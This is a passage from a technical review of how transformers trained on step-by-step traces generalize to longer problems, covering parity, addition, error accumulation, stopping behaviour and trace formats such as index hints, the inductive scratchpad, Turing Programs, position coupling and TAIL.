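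A larger difference between the test graphs and the training graphs, which come from different generators, is the number of edges leading into each candidate. In training, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang altered these edges without changing the right answer, the answer-only model's accuracy changed substantially, so the model was relying on this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't work on the seven-to-twelve-hop graphs, where both candidates have one incoming edge. The answer-only model might therefore have failed on graphs from the test generator even at three hops.

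The model trained on steps used a different shortcut, preferring nodes with few incoming and many outgoing edges when choosing its first step. This preference should still usually lead to the right branch in the test graphs, because they are built so that only nodes off the path receive extra incoming edges. The loss of a shortcut is therefore a less convincing explanation for this model's poor result. This model was also the only one of the five whose output had to grow with the number of hops, as in the cycle task.

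Scoring may also have widened the gap. The models generated their answers freely, and an answer-only model that guesses between two candidates is right half the time. A model that goes wrong in a long proof and never names a candidate doesn't benefit from guessing in this way.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use the same distribution of graphs in training and testing and change only the question. For example, every graph could consist of two separate chains of 13 nodes each. The question would give the start of one chain and two candidates, one from each chain, at the same distance from the start of their respective chains. Training could use distances of two to six steps and testing seven to twelve, with the graph size unchanged. The candidates would have the same number of connections, so counting edges would not reveal the answer.

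Both kinds of model would train on the same questions until they were equally accurate within the training range. For the model that writes steps, a random amount of filler before the trace would ensure that real steps had appeared at every output position the test requires. If the filler came only at the end, the model would learn that late positions never contain real steps. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) adds another useful control. Its maze experiments increase the number of hops while keeping the mazes at 30 nodes and, separately, increase the number of nodes while keeping the hops fixed.

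Even in this design, the trace would grow with the number of steps. By the twelfth step, an ordinary trace contains eleven earlier steps, and the model has to find the current node among them. Comparing runs where the model can see those earlier steps with runs where it cannot would show how much of the failure comes from the accumulated text.

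## Where does a written trace go wrong beyond the trained length?

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail on long traces. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 20-step trace is fully correct about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step trace only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To get nine out of ten 100-step traces right, the model would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.9%.

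On this account, nothing special happens at the edge of the trained range. Other explanations involve problems that arise beyond it. The model may have to use positions it never encountered in training, stop too early, attend to the wrong part of a longer input, or write only as many steps as its training traces had.

### Accumulation of small errors

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, give a more general version of the calculation. Suppose a problem requires the same operation n times in a row. Let ε be the probability that the model goes wrong at a step, and c the highest probability that it gets from a wrong state back to the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies:

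sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε). That value is close to zero if recovery is much rarer than error, which Dziri and colleagues consider reasonable for their tasks. Parity is an exception because a second wrong update cancels the first, so c equals ε and accuracy falls towards 50%.

Because ε is constant, the calculation predicts a smooth decline that starts inside the trained range and continues at the same rate beyond it. A model that gets 99% of 20-step traces right should get 98% of 40-step traces right. The parity models of Anil and colleagues were almost perfect at the trained lengths but poor on strings less than twice as long, a drop far too sharp for accumulated errors alone to explain.

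Dziri and colleagues also tested accumulation by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on scratchpads for multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem. The model was nearly perfect in-distribution and failed completely on larger problems. Training on the multiplication scratchpads for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, did not help. To locate the errors, the researchers sorted the intermediate values in each trace into four groups:

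- fully correct values, where everything they depend on is also correct
- local errors, where the model computes a wrong result from correct inputs
- propagation errors, where it computes correctly from wrong inputs
- restoration errors, where it reaches the correct value by an incorrect computation.

Almost all values near the start of the calculation were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model can perform single steps but cannot combine them. However, a single local error at step 3 of a 20-step chain can cause 17 propagation errors, so a large share of propagation errors doesn't show that single steps remain reliable as problems grow.

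Steps are also not independent in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes late in a long task when the earlier text contains mistakes. However, errors don't always accumulate. In experiments with small attention models, *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) finds that training on long enough traces kept inference stable beyond the trained length.

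### Mistakes at the start of the trace

Anil and colleagues found more direct evidence that accumulation isn't the whole explanation. They measured the accuracy of the first few entries in the parity trace for strings of different lengths. When the string was longer than those in training, the model made mistakes even on early entries.

The fifth entry depends only on the first five bits, whether the string has 15 bits or 35. If accumulating errors were the only problem, the model would be equally accurate on that entry at both lengths. Its lower accuracy on the longer strings means the extra bits must have disrupted the early steps. Anil and colleagues infer that the model had not learned to attend to the relevant part of a longer input.

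They fine-tuned a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters on the coin-flip version of parity, with worked examples in each prompt. Its error rate stayed roughly constant from one step to the next. The compounding calculation fits this model much better than it fits the models fine-tuned without worked examples, whose per-step error rate rose abruptly on longer inputs.

The worked examples may not account for all of this difference. The coin-flip problems give every flip a number and a person's name, and the trace repeats both, which could help the model find its place. When Anil and colleagues used a synthetic prompt style that the model handled poorly before fine-tuning, fine-tuning with worked examples also failed on longer instances. On variable assignment, adding worked examples to fine-tuning made little difference.

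### Unfamiliar positions and irrelevant input

In the padding experiment described earlier, Anil and colleagues used filler to keep all lengths and distances the same. They divided it at random between the left and right ends, as in this 8-bit instance:

```
Input:   - - - 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 - -
Trace:   - - - 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 - -
```

The filler helped only in part, so unfamiliar positions were one cause of failure but not the main one.

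The researchers then trained four models on padded strings, hiding different tokens from each. Suppose the string is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written three entries. To write the fourth, it needs only the fourth bit and the last entry. The four models received the following, where x marks a hidden token:

| Irrelevant tokens hidden | String | Trace so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
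| In the trace | 1 1 0 1 1 | x x 0 |
| In the string | x x x 1 x | 1 0 0 |
| In both | x x x 1 x | x x 0 |

Irrelevant bits in the string did more harm than old entries in the trace. The model made no errors on longer strings when both were hidden, so Anil and colleagues blame its failures mainly on these distractors.

The result clearly shows that the model had learned the update rule. It is less clear what went wrong without the masks, because hiding all the bits except the one it needs also tells the model which bit comes next. Without the masks, the model might have known which bit it needed but been distracted by the others, or it might have lost its place in the string.

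A more recent error analysis also points to the search for the next item as a source of error. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models with up to about 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including coin flips, multiplication and object counting. They classified the mistakes in each trace and found that one or two types usually accounted for most of them. As problems needed more steps, these types became much more common, while the total for all other types changed little.

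On problems with 50 coin flips, 78.6% of the errors by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were wrong names. For example, the model might begin a step with Alexander when the next person in the problem is Matthew. Wrong updates to the coin's state were not a leading type of error for any of the four models.

Li and colleagues then switched off individual attention heads, the units that perform attention within each layer, where errors occurred. This often restored the correct token. When they chose where to intervene using the known error locations, Qwen2.5's average accuracy on the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. Where switching off a head restored the correct token, the network must already have had the information it needed but that head outweighed it, which fits distraction better than a complete loss of place.

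These models had seen unknown amounts of similar text in pretraining, so 50 flips may not be a clean test of going beyond the trained length. This is also not a fixed limit for models of this size, since Qwen3-8B solved 98.8% of the same problems. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that keeping track of position is still a weak point. In its experiments, irrelevant blocks of text disrupted the processing of each item far less than they disrupted a counter that the model wrote and reread at every step.

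### Stopping too early

A language model normally ends its output by generating a special end token. If all its training outputs are short, it may learn to generate this token after a certain length, even when the task is unfinished. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated this problem from the ability to produce the right content.

They used SCAN, a synthetic task in which a model turns commands such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions. The outputs are answers and not traces, but the model has to decide when to stop in the same way. In one experiment, the training outputs had up to 22 tokens and the test outputs up to 48. The researchers scored each model by exact match under three conditions:

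| | Transformer | LSTM (an older, recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the end token, stops by itself | 0% | 16% |
| Trained with the end token, made to stop at the correct length | 53% | 18% |
| Trained without the end token, made to stop at the correct length | 58% | 61% |

The transformer could produce the right content for over half of the long outputs, but it always stopped at the wrong point. Correcting the LSTM's stopping point barely helped, but removing the end token from its training helped a great deal, apparently because learning when to stop had harmed its ability to produce the content. Newman and colleagues found that the LSTM's hidden states stopped changing normally once the end token became the most likely choice.

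About 80% of the long test commands also followed a pattern that was missing from training, which lowered all the scores. With a limit of 26 tokens, the training data included more examples of this pattern, and the transformer scored 0%, 76% and 82% under the three conditions.

Early stopping can therefore reduce exact match to zero in a model that produces much of the content correctly. But it can't explain the parity failures, because the models still did poorly on longer strings in the padding experiment, where every trace ended at the same position. Li and colleagues also had error types for traces with too few or too many steps, and neither was a leading type for any of the four models on any of the seven tasks.

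### Imitation of the trained number of steps

A model may also lengthen or shorten its trace to match the length of those in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with two operations on strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applied in that order, they turn LAMP into YNZC, which appears in the trace, and then into NZCY, which is the answer.

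After training only on four-letter strings, the model solved all four-letter problems and none with two, three, five or six letters. In one example, it gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. The researchers also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on problems with exactly two operations. Both scored 100% on two operations and at most 0.26% on one or three.

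If accumulated errors explained the failures, accuracy should be higher on problems with fewer steps, so failures on shorter problems are especially informative. In one case, a model that had learned to apply the alphabet operation twice was given a problem that required it only once. The correct result for AABD was NNOQ. The model wrote four stray letters followed by NNOQ, then applied the operation again and answered AABD. It could perform the operation, but it also added the second step found in every training example.

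The length experiments by Zhao and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. When every training string has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the input has". The cycle task has the same ambiguity, since all its training traces have six steps. Zhao and colleagues found that padding short texts to a fixed length did not help, but that joining texts and cutting them into segments did, which they attribute to a wider range of lengths in training.

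Varying the training lengths is not always enough, since models that Anil and colleagues trained on parity strings of many lengths still failed on longer ones. Copying a single trained length is therefore a good explanation for Zhao and colleagues' results, but not for the parity results.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

Zhao and colleagues tested new combinations of their two operations and found extreme cases of correct traces with wrong answers, and of wrong traces with correct answers. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth wrote the correct trace in 100% of cases but the correct answer in only 0.01%. The trace contained only the result of the first operation, so the model made its mistake while computing the answer.

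Another model was trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in reverse. All its answers were correct even though none of its traces were, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the final result. When the researchers introduced an operation for which order does matter, traces and answers both scored 0% in the reversed order. These tests used new combinations rather than longer traces, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the two kinds of mismatch occur on harder problems.

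Dziri and colleagues report that when their model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its trace contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. They suggest that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. They describe this problem size as unseen in training, although it falls within the range they give for answer-only fine-tuning. The figure covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the model was right.

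On the 50-flip coin problems of Li and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B often completed the steps and then gave the wrong answer. It solved 71% of the problems, and 72.4% of its errors came from copying the coin's final state incorrectly after the last step. If each failed problem counts as one error, this happened on about 21% of all problems.

On ordinary question sets, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that an error early in the trace carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, and a late error in 22.5%. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached the right answer despite it. The two rates are hard to compare because question difficulty also varied, but recovery was common at both positions. The compounding calculation assumes that models rarely recover. That assumption may suit long multiplication, but it would make the calculation too pessimistic for these questions.

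## Which trace formats carry over to more steps?

Models often fail on longer problems because they cannot identify which input item they need next, or because the trace reaches positions they were not trained on. A better trace format might prevent this by making every step look the same to the model, however long the problem is. Since 2023, several groups have designed such formats, and some of their models stay accurate on problems twice as long as any in training. Most of these groups also changed something besides the trace, such as the positional encoding or the way the question is written, which makes it harder to tell how much the trace format itself helps.

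### A conjecture about short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for predicting which formats will work. The rule uses RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. A RASP program can change each token in a sequence separately, or combine information from several tokens as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

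RASP can express some computations that a transformer could perform with the right weights but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a more restricted version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"). A RASP-L program can check whether one position comes before another, or move to the next or previous position, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving the input's length to find its middle. The researchers expect that a transformer that learns this kind of arithmetic on 20 tokens would need different positional encodings for 50.

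According to their conjecture, a transformer that has become nearly perfect in-distribution is likely to generalize to longer instances under three conditions:

- **Realizability:** a single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can produce the correct next token at every input length.
- **Simplicity:** a short RASP-L program can do the same.
- **Diversity:** the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other instances.

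The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. A counting task shows why diversity matters. Given 2 and 5, for instance, the model has to write 2 3 4 5. A model trained on sequences of many lengths up to 50 was nearly perfect at length 100, but Zhou and colleagues saw no generalization when all the training sequences had the same length.

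The conjecture is about predicting the next token, so it also applies to traces. An answer-only parity model has to process the whole string in one pass, and Zhou and colleagues could not write a simple RASP-L program for that. A trace reduces the work to one update per token, but in the format of Anil and colleagues, the model can find the right bit only by its position. Results on copying tasks suggest that this kind of lookup is difficult. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained to copy strings of up to 40 different symbols could copy strings of 50 perfectly, because the model can use each symbol to find the next one. Models trained to copy strings made from only two symbols failed on longer strings.

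### A parity trace that helps and a mode trace that hurts

To make the lookup easier, Zhou and colleagues put index hints in the parity problem. These are marker tokens, one before each bit, which the trace repeats. For the string 1 1 0 1, the format looks like this:

```
Input:   a1 b1 c0 d1
Trace:   + a - b + d -
```

The trace starts with a plus sign, for even. For each 1 in order, the model finds its marker, copies it and flips the sign. The last sign is the answer, here a minus for odd. To continue from "b +", the model only has to find the next 1 after marker b, so it never needs to count positions.

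The researchers trained 20 models from different random starting weights for each maximum training length. They packed several problems into each training sequence and shifted the sequences at random, so the models practised every position. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, as were all the models trained on up to 40 bits. Without a trace, models did no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than those in training. A different trace, which gives the sum of the bits modulo 10 and then the answer, produced no significant generalization to 50 bits. But the example of that format has no index hints, so the two traces differ in more than one way.

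The successful result mostly shows that the models can handle longer inputs, and is weaker evidence that they can handle more steps. This trace has one update for each 1 in the string, and a random 50-bit string has about 25 ones. About 8% of random 40-bit strings have at least that many, so the training data for models trained on up to 40 bits already included many traces as long as a typical test trace. The test was harder for models trained on up to 30 bits, since only about one random 30-bit string in 6,000 has 25 or more ones.

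The mode task, in which the model has to find the most frequent symbol, gave the opposite result. For a b b c b a c b, the answer is b. Answer-only models generalized well, and the task has a simple RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues trained models to write a trace that listed the symbols in sorted order. This slowed training and significantly lowered final-answer accuracy on inputs of 50 symbols. Listing the symbols in order of appearance, which required no sorting, had a similar effect.

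Together, these results support the conjecture better than the parity result alone. Only the parity trace makes the next token easier for a transformer to compute, though a person might find either trace helpful. The evidence is limited because the researchers called a task hard when they could not write a simple program for it, and someone else might find one. They also acknowledge that the conjecture can't predict how far a model will generalize. Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because they expect a large network with random starting weights to mix many computations.

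### Reversed addition and long carries

Writing the answer backwards can make addition easier for a model, even without a separate trace. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on every digit in the problem. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. If the model starts with the last digit, each digit depends only on the current column and the carry. The model can work out the carry from the previous column and the digit it just wrote.

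With index hints and the answer reversed, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes:

```
a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9
```

Index hints allowed models to generalize on sums of random numbers, whether they wrote the answer's digits in the usual order or in reverse. Random numbers rarely produce long carry chains, however, so Zhou and colleagues also tested problems in which the carry passes through the whole number. Most models that wrote the answer in reverse had perfect accuracy on 50-digit problems of this kind once the maximum training length exceeded 40 digits. Models that used the usual order did not generalize to these problems at all.

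When the researchers then changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common, models generalized to the hard problems even when they wrote the answer in the usual order. This fits the diversity condition, because when long carries are rare in training, a model can do well with a rule that uses only a few columns.

Reversed addition is a form of answer-only training, because the target contains no steps apart from the digits of the answer. In the addition experiment by Nye and colleagues, the scratchpad started with the last digits but the answer-only target started with the first, so some of the scratchpad's advantage may have come from the order of the digits.

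### The inductive scratchpad

Index hints help the model find the next item, but the trace still gets longer with every step. Abbe and colleagues designed the inductive scratchpad to remove this difference as well. It applies to any task in which each state follows from the question Q and the previous state:

s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1])

The function g is the same at every step. In the cycle task, a state is the current node, and g follows the edge that leaves it. The inductive version of the trace a>x>q>a; 0 puts a separator after each state, and the model sees only part of what it has written:

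| The model writes | It can see |
|---|---|
| a | the question |
| x | the question, a # |
| q | the question, x # |
| a; 0 | the question, q # |

The separator (#) marks the end of each state. Attention masking hides all the earlier states except the last one, and the software renumbers the positions so that this state always seems to come directly after the question. A program could get the same effect by deleting the old states and giving the model a new, short input each time. Training uses the same masks and position numbers, so a trace with six steps becomes six separate examples of moving from one state to the next.

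This also prevents the model from learning to stop after six steps, the length of every training trace in the cycle task. The model can't tell from the visible text or the position numbers how many steps it has taken, so it has to use the current node and the question to decide whether to stop. This would explain why a model trained on six steps could solve problems with twelve.

For parity, Abbe and colleagues also changed the input. They spread the bits at random over 60 slots and filled the other slots with blanks. Each state gives the slot number of the next bit, the value of the bit and the running parity. With only eight slots, 1 1 0 1 could look like this:

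```
Slot:    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
Input:   _ 1 _ 1 0 _ _ 1
Trace:   [1]1,1 # [3]1,0 # [4]0,0 # [7]1,1 # [8]_,1
```

The last state points past the end of the input and repeats the answer. Because the number of slots is fixed, the models train on every input position even when the training strings are short. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, they generalized to 50 bits, and some to 55.

One of the two addition formats tested spreads the digits over slots, as in the parity task, and uses pointers to find them. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits generalized to 18 or 20 digits, depending on the random starting weights.

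The other format rotates both numbers at every step, so the model never has to search for a digit. This is how it computes 38 + 94:

```
qr$38 + tw$94 = $mbzp | 0
8qr$3 + 4tw$9 = 2$mbz | 1
38qr$ + 94tw$ = 32$mb | 1
132$mb
```

The letters are random filler, the dollar signs mark the ends of the numbers, and the digit after the bar is the carry. The next two digits to add are always at the right-hand ends of the two numbers. In the first line these are 8 and 4, which give 12, so the second line has a 2 in the answer and a carry of 1. When both numbers end in a dollar sign, the model adds any final carry and stops. The model cannot see old states, including the original question. Models trained on numbers of up to 4 digits generalized to 26 digits, and some generalized to 30.

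Going from 4 to 26 looks far better than going from 10 to 18, but it uses a less natural input. The filler makes every problem the same size, and the rotation puts the relevant digits in the same place each time. A longer number therefore mainly adds repetitions of a familiar step, which this format handles well. The result is weak evidence of whether a model can work through a longer question.

### Turing Programs

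*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) took a related approach based on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, fixed rules determine what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which internal state the machine enters. A Turing machine can run any algorithm, and each step changes at most one cell of the tape.

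A Turing Program is a trace in which every line is a copy of the previous line with a small change. In the compact notation that Hou and colleagues used for addition, 29 + 57 becomes:

```
29+57
2j+5h(1,6)      9 + 7 = 16, so carry 1 and write 6
c+f(0,86)       2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so carry 0 and write 8
86
```

The comments on the right are not part of the trace. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits in use. The brackets contain the carry and the part of the answer found so far. On the next line, the model drops the marked digits and marks the ones to their left. With longer numbers, nearly all of each line is copied.

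This format needs a model that can copy long strings, so Hou and colleagues used a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which earlier work had found good for copying. With Hard-ALiBi, some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens, while the others attend to the whole context without position information. The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter transformer from scratch on numbers of up to 50 digits, and it was 98% accurate on 100-digit addition.

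That is a demanding test, because the trace repeats the whole tape at every step. The trace for a 100-digit sum has roughly 16,000 tokens. If any wrong token spoils the answer, 98% accuracy requires an error rate of about one token in 800,000. This result shows that a small model can make errors rare enough to have little effect on accuracy, even though they accumulate over long traces.

At test time, the model can also use only about the last 500 tokens, which is little more than two lines of the trace at the start of a 100-digit sum. The question and earlier lines soon fall outside this window, as they do in the rotating format of Abbe and colleagues, but the model can continue because each line contains everything it needs.

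The same approach worked on multiplication. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, models were about 97% accurate at multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. Hou and colleagues also trained a model to simulate stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that fits a formula to data by adjusting it after each example. After training on problems with up to 50 examples, the model was over 95% accurate on problems with 80, counting small rounding errors as correct. A model trained to give the final result immediately did much worse.

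To test the approach more generally, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines and trained models to predict a single step of each. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. This doesn't show that the models could run the machines for many steps, and the researchers note that accumulated errors might prevent it.

They also proved that a RASP program can simulate a Turing machine under certain conditions. Their program tracks its position while copying by matching the last n tokens, so it requires that no run of n tokens occur twice on the tape. Random digits usually meet this requirement if n is large enough, but a number such as 7777777777 does not. High accuracy on random numbers may therefore hide failures on repetitive ones.

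### The same trace with different positions

The experiments by Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, separate the trace from the positional encoding more clearly. They used position coupling, which gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. For parity, they kept the trace of Anil and colleagues and gave each entry the number of the matching bit:

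```
Tokens:      1 1 0 1 = 1 0 0 1
Positions:   2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5
```

The model can find the bit it needs from the position numbers, so the input doesn't need index hints. During training, the numbering starts at a random value, which gives the model practice with the higher numbers that longer strings require.

Cho and colleagues compared this method with three others: no positional encoding, Rotary, and FIRE, a learned encoding based on distance. Without a trace, all three fell to 50% accuracy, the level of chance, on strings slightly longer than those in training. With the trace, the models with FIRE or no encoding generalized to 35 bits. A model with both the trace and position coupling was nearly perfect up to 100 bits. The trace therefore helped a little on its own, and much more when position coupling marked which bit each step needed.

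They found a similar pattern when they added several numbers at once. The trace contains the running total after each number, with its digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201:

```
057+048+096=000>750>501>102
```

Each token has two position numbers, one for its column and one for its place in the list of numbers. To write the next total, the model needs only the previous total and the next number, however long the list is.

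Models with 63 million parameters were trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers, each with 1 to 10 digits. With the trace and position coupling, median exact match was at least 90% for sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. The trace also extended the range of models with FIRE or no positional encoding, but these failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each. In multiplication, a version with three position numbers per token, trained on 10 digits by 10, reached at least 78.55% median exact match on problems of up to 20 digits by 15.

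### Turing-machine imitation in a pretrained model

The methods above mostly use small transformers trained from scratch, often with special encodings or masks. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, instead changed only the training text and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They call their method TAIL, short for Turing machine imitation learning. A Python program solves each problem and writes the trace as it runs, following three rules:

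- The trace includes every step in order, with all loops written out in full.
- Each step is small and contains no loop of its own.
- Before each calculation, the trace repeats the values that the calculation needs.

Hua and colleagues created 18 tasks from eight types of algorithm, each with short, medium and long problems. They trained models on 100,000 short problems and tested them on all three lengths. In additional tests on one task of each type, they report that the models generalized to sequences 5 to 10 times as long as those in training.

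They compared TAIL with index hints and reversed answers on a difficult form of addition, in which the numbers vary in length and have decimal places:

| Format | Short (training range) | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | 57.0% | 34.5% | 24.0% |
| Reversed answers | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| TAIL | 97.0% | 92.5% | 86.5% |

TAIL is much more accurate than reversed answers in every range, but most of that advantage is already present in the training range. From short to long problems, accuracy falls by 4.5 points with reversed answers and 10.5 with TAIL, which leaves both with about 89% of their initial accuracy. TAIL clearly helps the model learn this version of addition, but the comparison doesn't show that accuracy declines more slowly with TAIL than with reversed answers.

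Hua and colleagues also trained models with one of the three rules removed. These are the results on long problems, with an average over one task from each of the eight types:

| Trace | Average | Recursion | Greedy algorithm | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAIL | 81.6% | 87.0% | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| Needed values not repeated | 70.9% | 84.8% | 30.8% | 74.8% |
| Larger steps | 55.7% | 32.0% | 16.0% | 61.0% |
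| Loops not written out in full | 55.4% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 74.2% |

The researchers conclude that removing any of the three sharply lowers accuracy. This is true on average but not for every task. Repeating the needed values made little difference on recursion, and accuracy on dynamic programming (which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems) was slightly higher without it. Small steps and complete loops usually mattered more. The weaker effect of repetition may help explain why Kazemnejad and colleagues saw little benefit from repeating parts of the input in their traces.

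The comparison covers only problems beyond the training range. Without scores on short problems, it can't show whether a rule helped the model generalize or just learn the task. TAIL does show that changing only the text can produce accurate answers well beyond the trained length. But Qwen had already processed long texts in pretraining, so it probably needed less help with unfamiliar positions than a model trained from scratch.

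### How much is due to the trace?

The formats differ in how far beyond training they worked, and also in what else the researchers changed:

| Study | Task | Trained on up to | Generalized to | Changes besides the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Parity | 40 bits | 50 bits | Index hints in the input |
| Abbe and colleagues | Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits | Blanks in the input, masking, renumbering |
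| Abbe and colleagues | Addition with slots | 10 digits | 18 to 20 digits | The same |
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition with rotation | 4 digits | 26 to 30 digits | Filler in the input, masking, renumbering |
| Hou and colleagues | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | Hard-ALiBi, limited view of earlier text |
| Cho and colleagues | Adding several numbers | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | Position coupling, zeros before shorter numbers |
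| Hua and colleagues | Tasks from eight types of algorithm | Short range | 5 to 10 times the length | None (pretrained model) |

The studies also set different standards for success. Abbe and colleagues require more than 80% accuracy from the median model when they compare parity methods, while Hou and colleagues report 98% accuracy at 100 digits.

Several experiments, including the position-coupling results, keep the trace the same and change only how the model handles positions. Hou and colleagues compared encodings for addition and found that the trace extended the range well when combined with Hard-ALiBi. Zhou and colleagues replaced their usual encoding, which learns a separate setting for each position, with Rotary and got worse generalization across their tasks. Even with a good trace, then, a small model trained from scratch needs a reliable way to find the information for the next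 step.

It is harder to tell which parts of the inductive scratchpad help. On parity and addition, Abbe and colleagues compare their results mainly with those of other papers, which used different models, data and input formats. A better control would be an ordinary scratchpad with the same blanks and slot numbers, but without masking or renumbering. In Anil and colleagues' masking experiment, hiding old trace entries helped parity models less than hiding irrelevant bits did. The inductive scratchpad leaves all the bits visible, so the slot numbers may be responsible for much of the improvement.

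Abbe and colleagues give several reasons why a distance-based encoding is unlikely to replace masking. The main one is that it doesn't stop the model from using older states. Even if each layer can attend only to nearby tokens, information from further back can still reach a token through several layers. A rule that lets the last token of a state attend to the whole previous state would also let the first token attend to most of the state before that.

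### Differences between training runs

Random starting weights had a large effect in several of these studies. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 parity models on inputs of up to 30 bits, and only some were perfect at 50 bits. Abbe and colleagues reported the median of ten models for each length experiment because the results varied so much. The results were also sensitive to dropout and weight decay, which limit how closely a network fits its training data. Hou and colleagues trained five addition models and found large differences between them on longer problems, though smaller than in some earlier work.

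Models with the same trace format and training data can therefore learn procedures that give the same answers on short problems but different answers on long ones. A good format makes the intended procedure more likely, but a model can be highly accurate in the training range without having learned it. Someone who can test only on easy problems has no simple way to choose the best run.

### The designer has to know the algorithm

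All these formats require the designer to work out the solution before writing the training traces, including what information each step needs and when the procedure should stop. Position coupling also requires knowing which tokens belong together. Hua and colleagues call TAIL universal because a Turing machine can run any algorithm, but they still need a separate Python program for each task.

Abbe and colleagues point out that supervised scratchpads have limited practical use, because a program that can write the correct steps can usually solve the problem without a transformer. Training a transformer makes more sense when computing the steps is practical for the training set but not for every new problem, or when the data already include explanations. Hou and colleagues describe their traces as potentially very long and cumbersome, and present their results as evidence that length generalization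 is possible, not as a practical method.

These formats could still be useful when people can explain easy problems but can't solve hard ones, if the hard problems need the same operation more times, as in adding 100-digit numbers. This excludes hard problems that need a new kind of step, because the designer has no correct example of that step to put in the training data.

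## Is it the step labels or the extra computation that helps?

Designing a correct trace for each task would be unnecessary if traces helped only by adding computation, and not by labelling sub-results.

Extra tokens increase the range of functions a transformer could compute with the right weights. Without a scratchpad, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰. Abbe and colleagues explain that a long enough scratchpad lets it compute anything an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time, but a scratchpad whose length grows only logarithmically with the input leaves it within TC⁰.

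Even if the right weights exist, training may never find them. If no small change to the initial weights makes the answers more accurate than guessing, training has no signal for how to adjust them.

### How many tokens must the model combine?

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with the globality degree. Roughly, it is the smallest number of input tokens that a model must look at together to learn anything about the answer. For an input X of n tokens with answer Y, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies:

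I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ, for some constant c

I is mutual information, or how much you can learn about one fact from others. X[S] is the tokens at the chosen positions, and P̂ is the histogram of how many times each token occurs in the whole input. The condition allows the information to shrink as inputs grow, but not exponentially.

Suppose the answer is the parity of the first four bits of a long random string, and those bits are 1 1 0 1. A model that looks at only the first three learns nothing about the answer, because the fourth bit is equally likely to leave the parity even or make it odd. The histogram of the string is little help, since it also counts all the other bits. The model therefore needs all four bits at once. More generally, it needs k bits at once to find the parity of k bits, for k up to half the length of the string.

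When the trace records the running parity, each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit, so the globality is 2 whether k is 4 or 200. Small transformers trained on such traces learned the parity of the first 200 bits of 400-bit strings from all ten random starting points.

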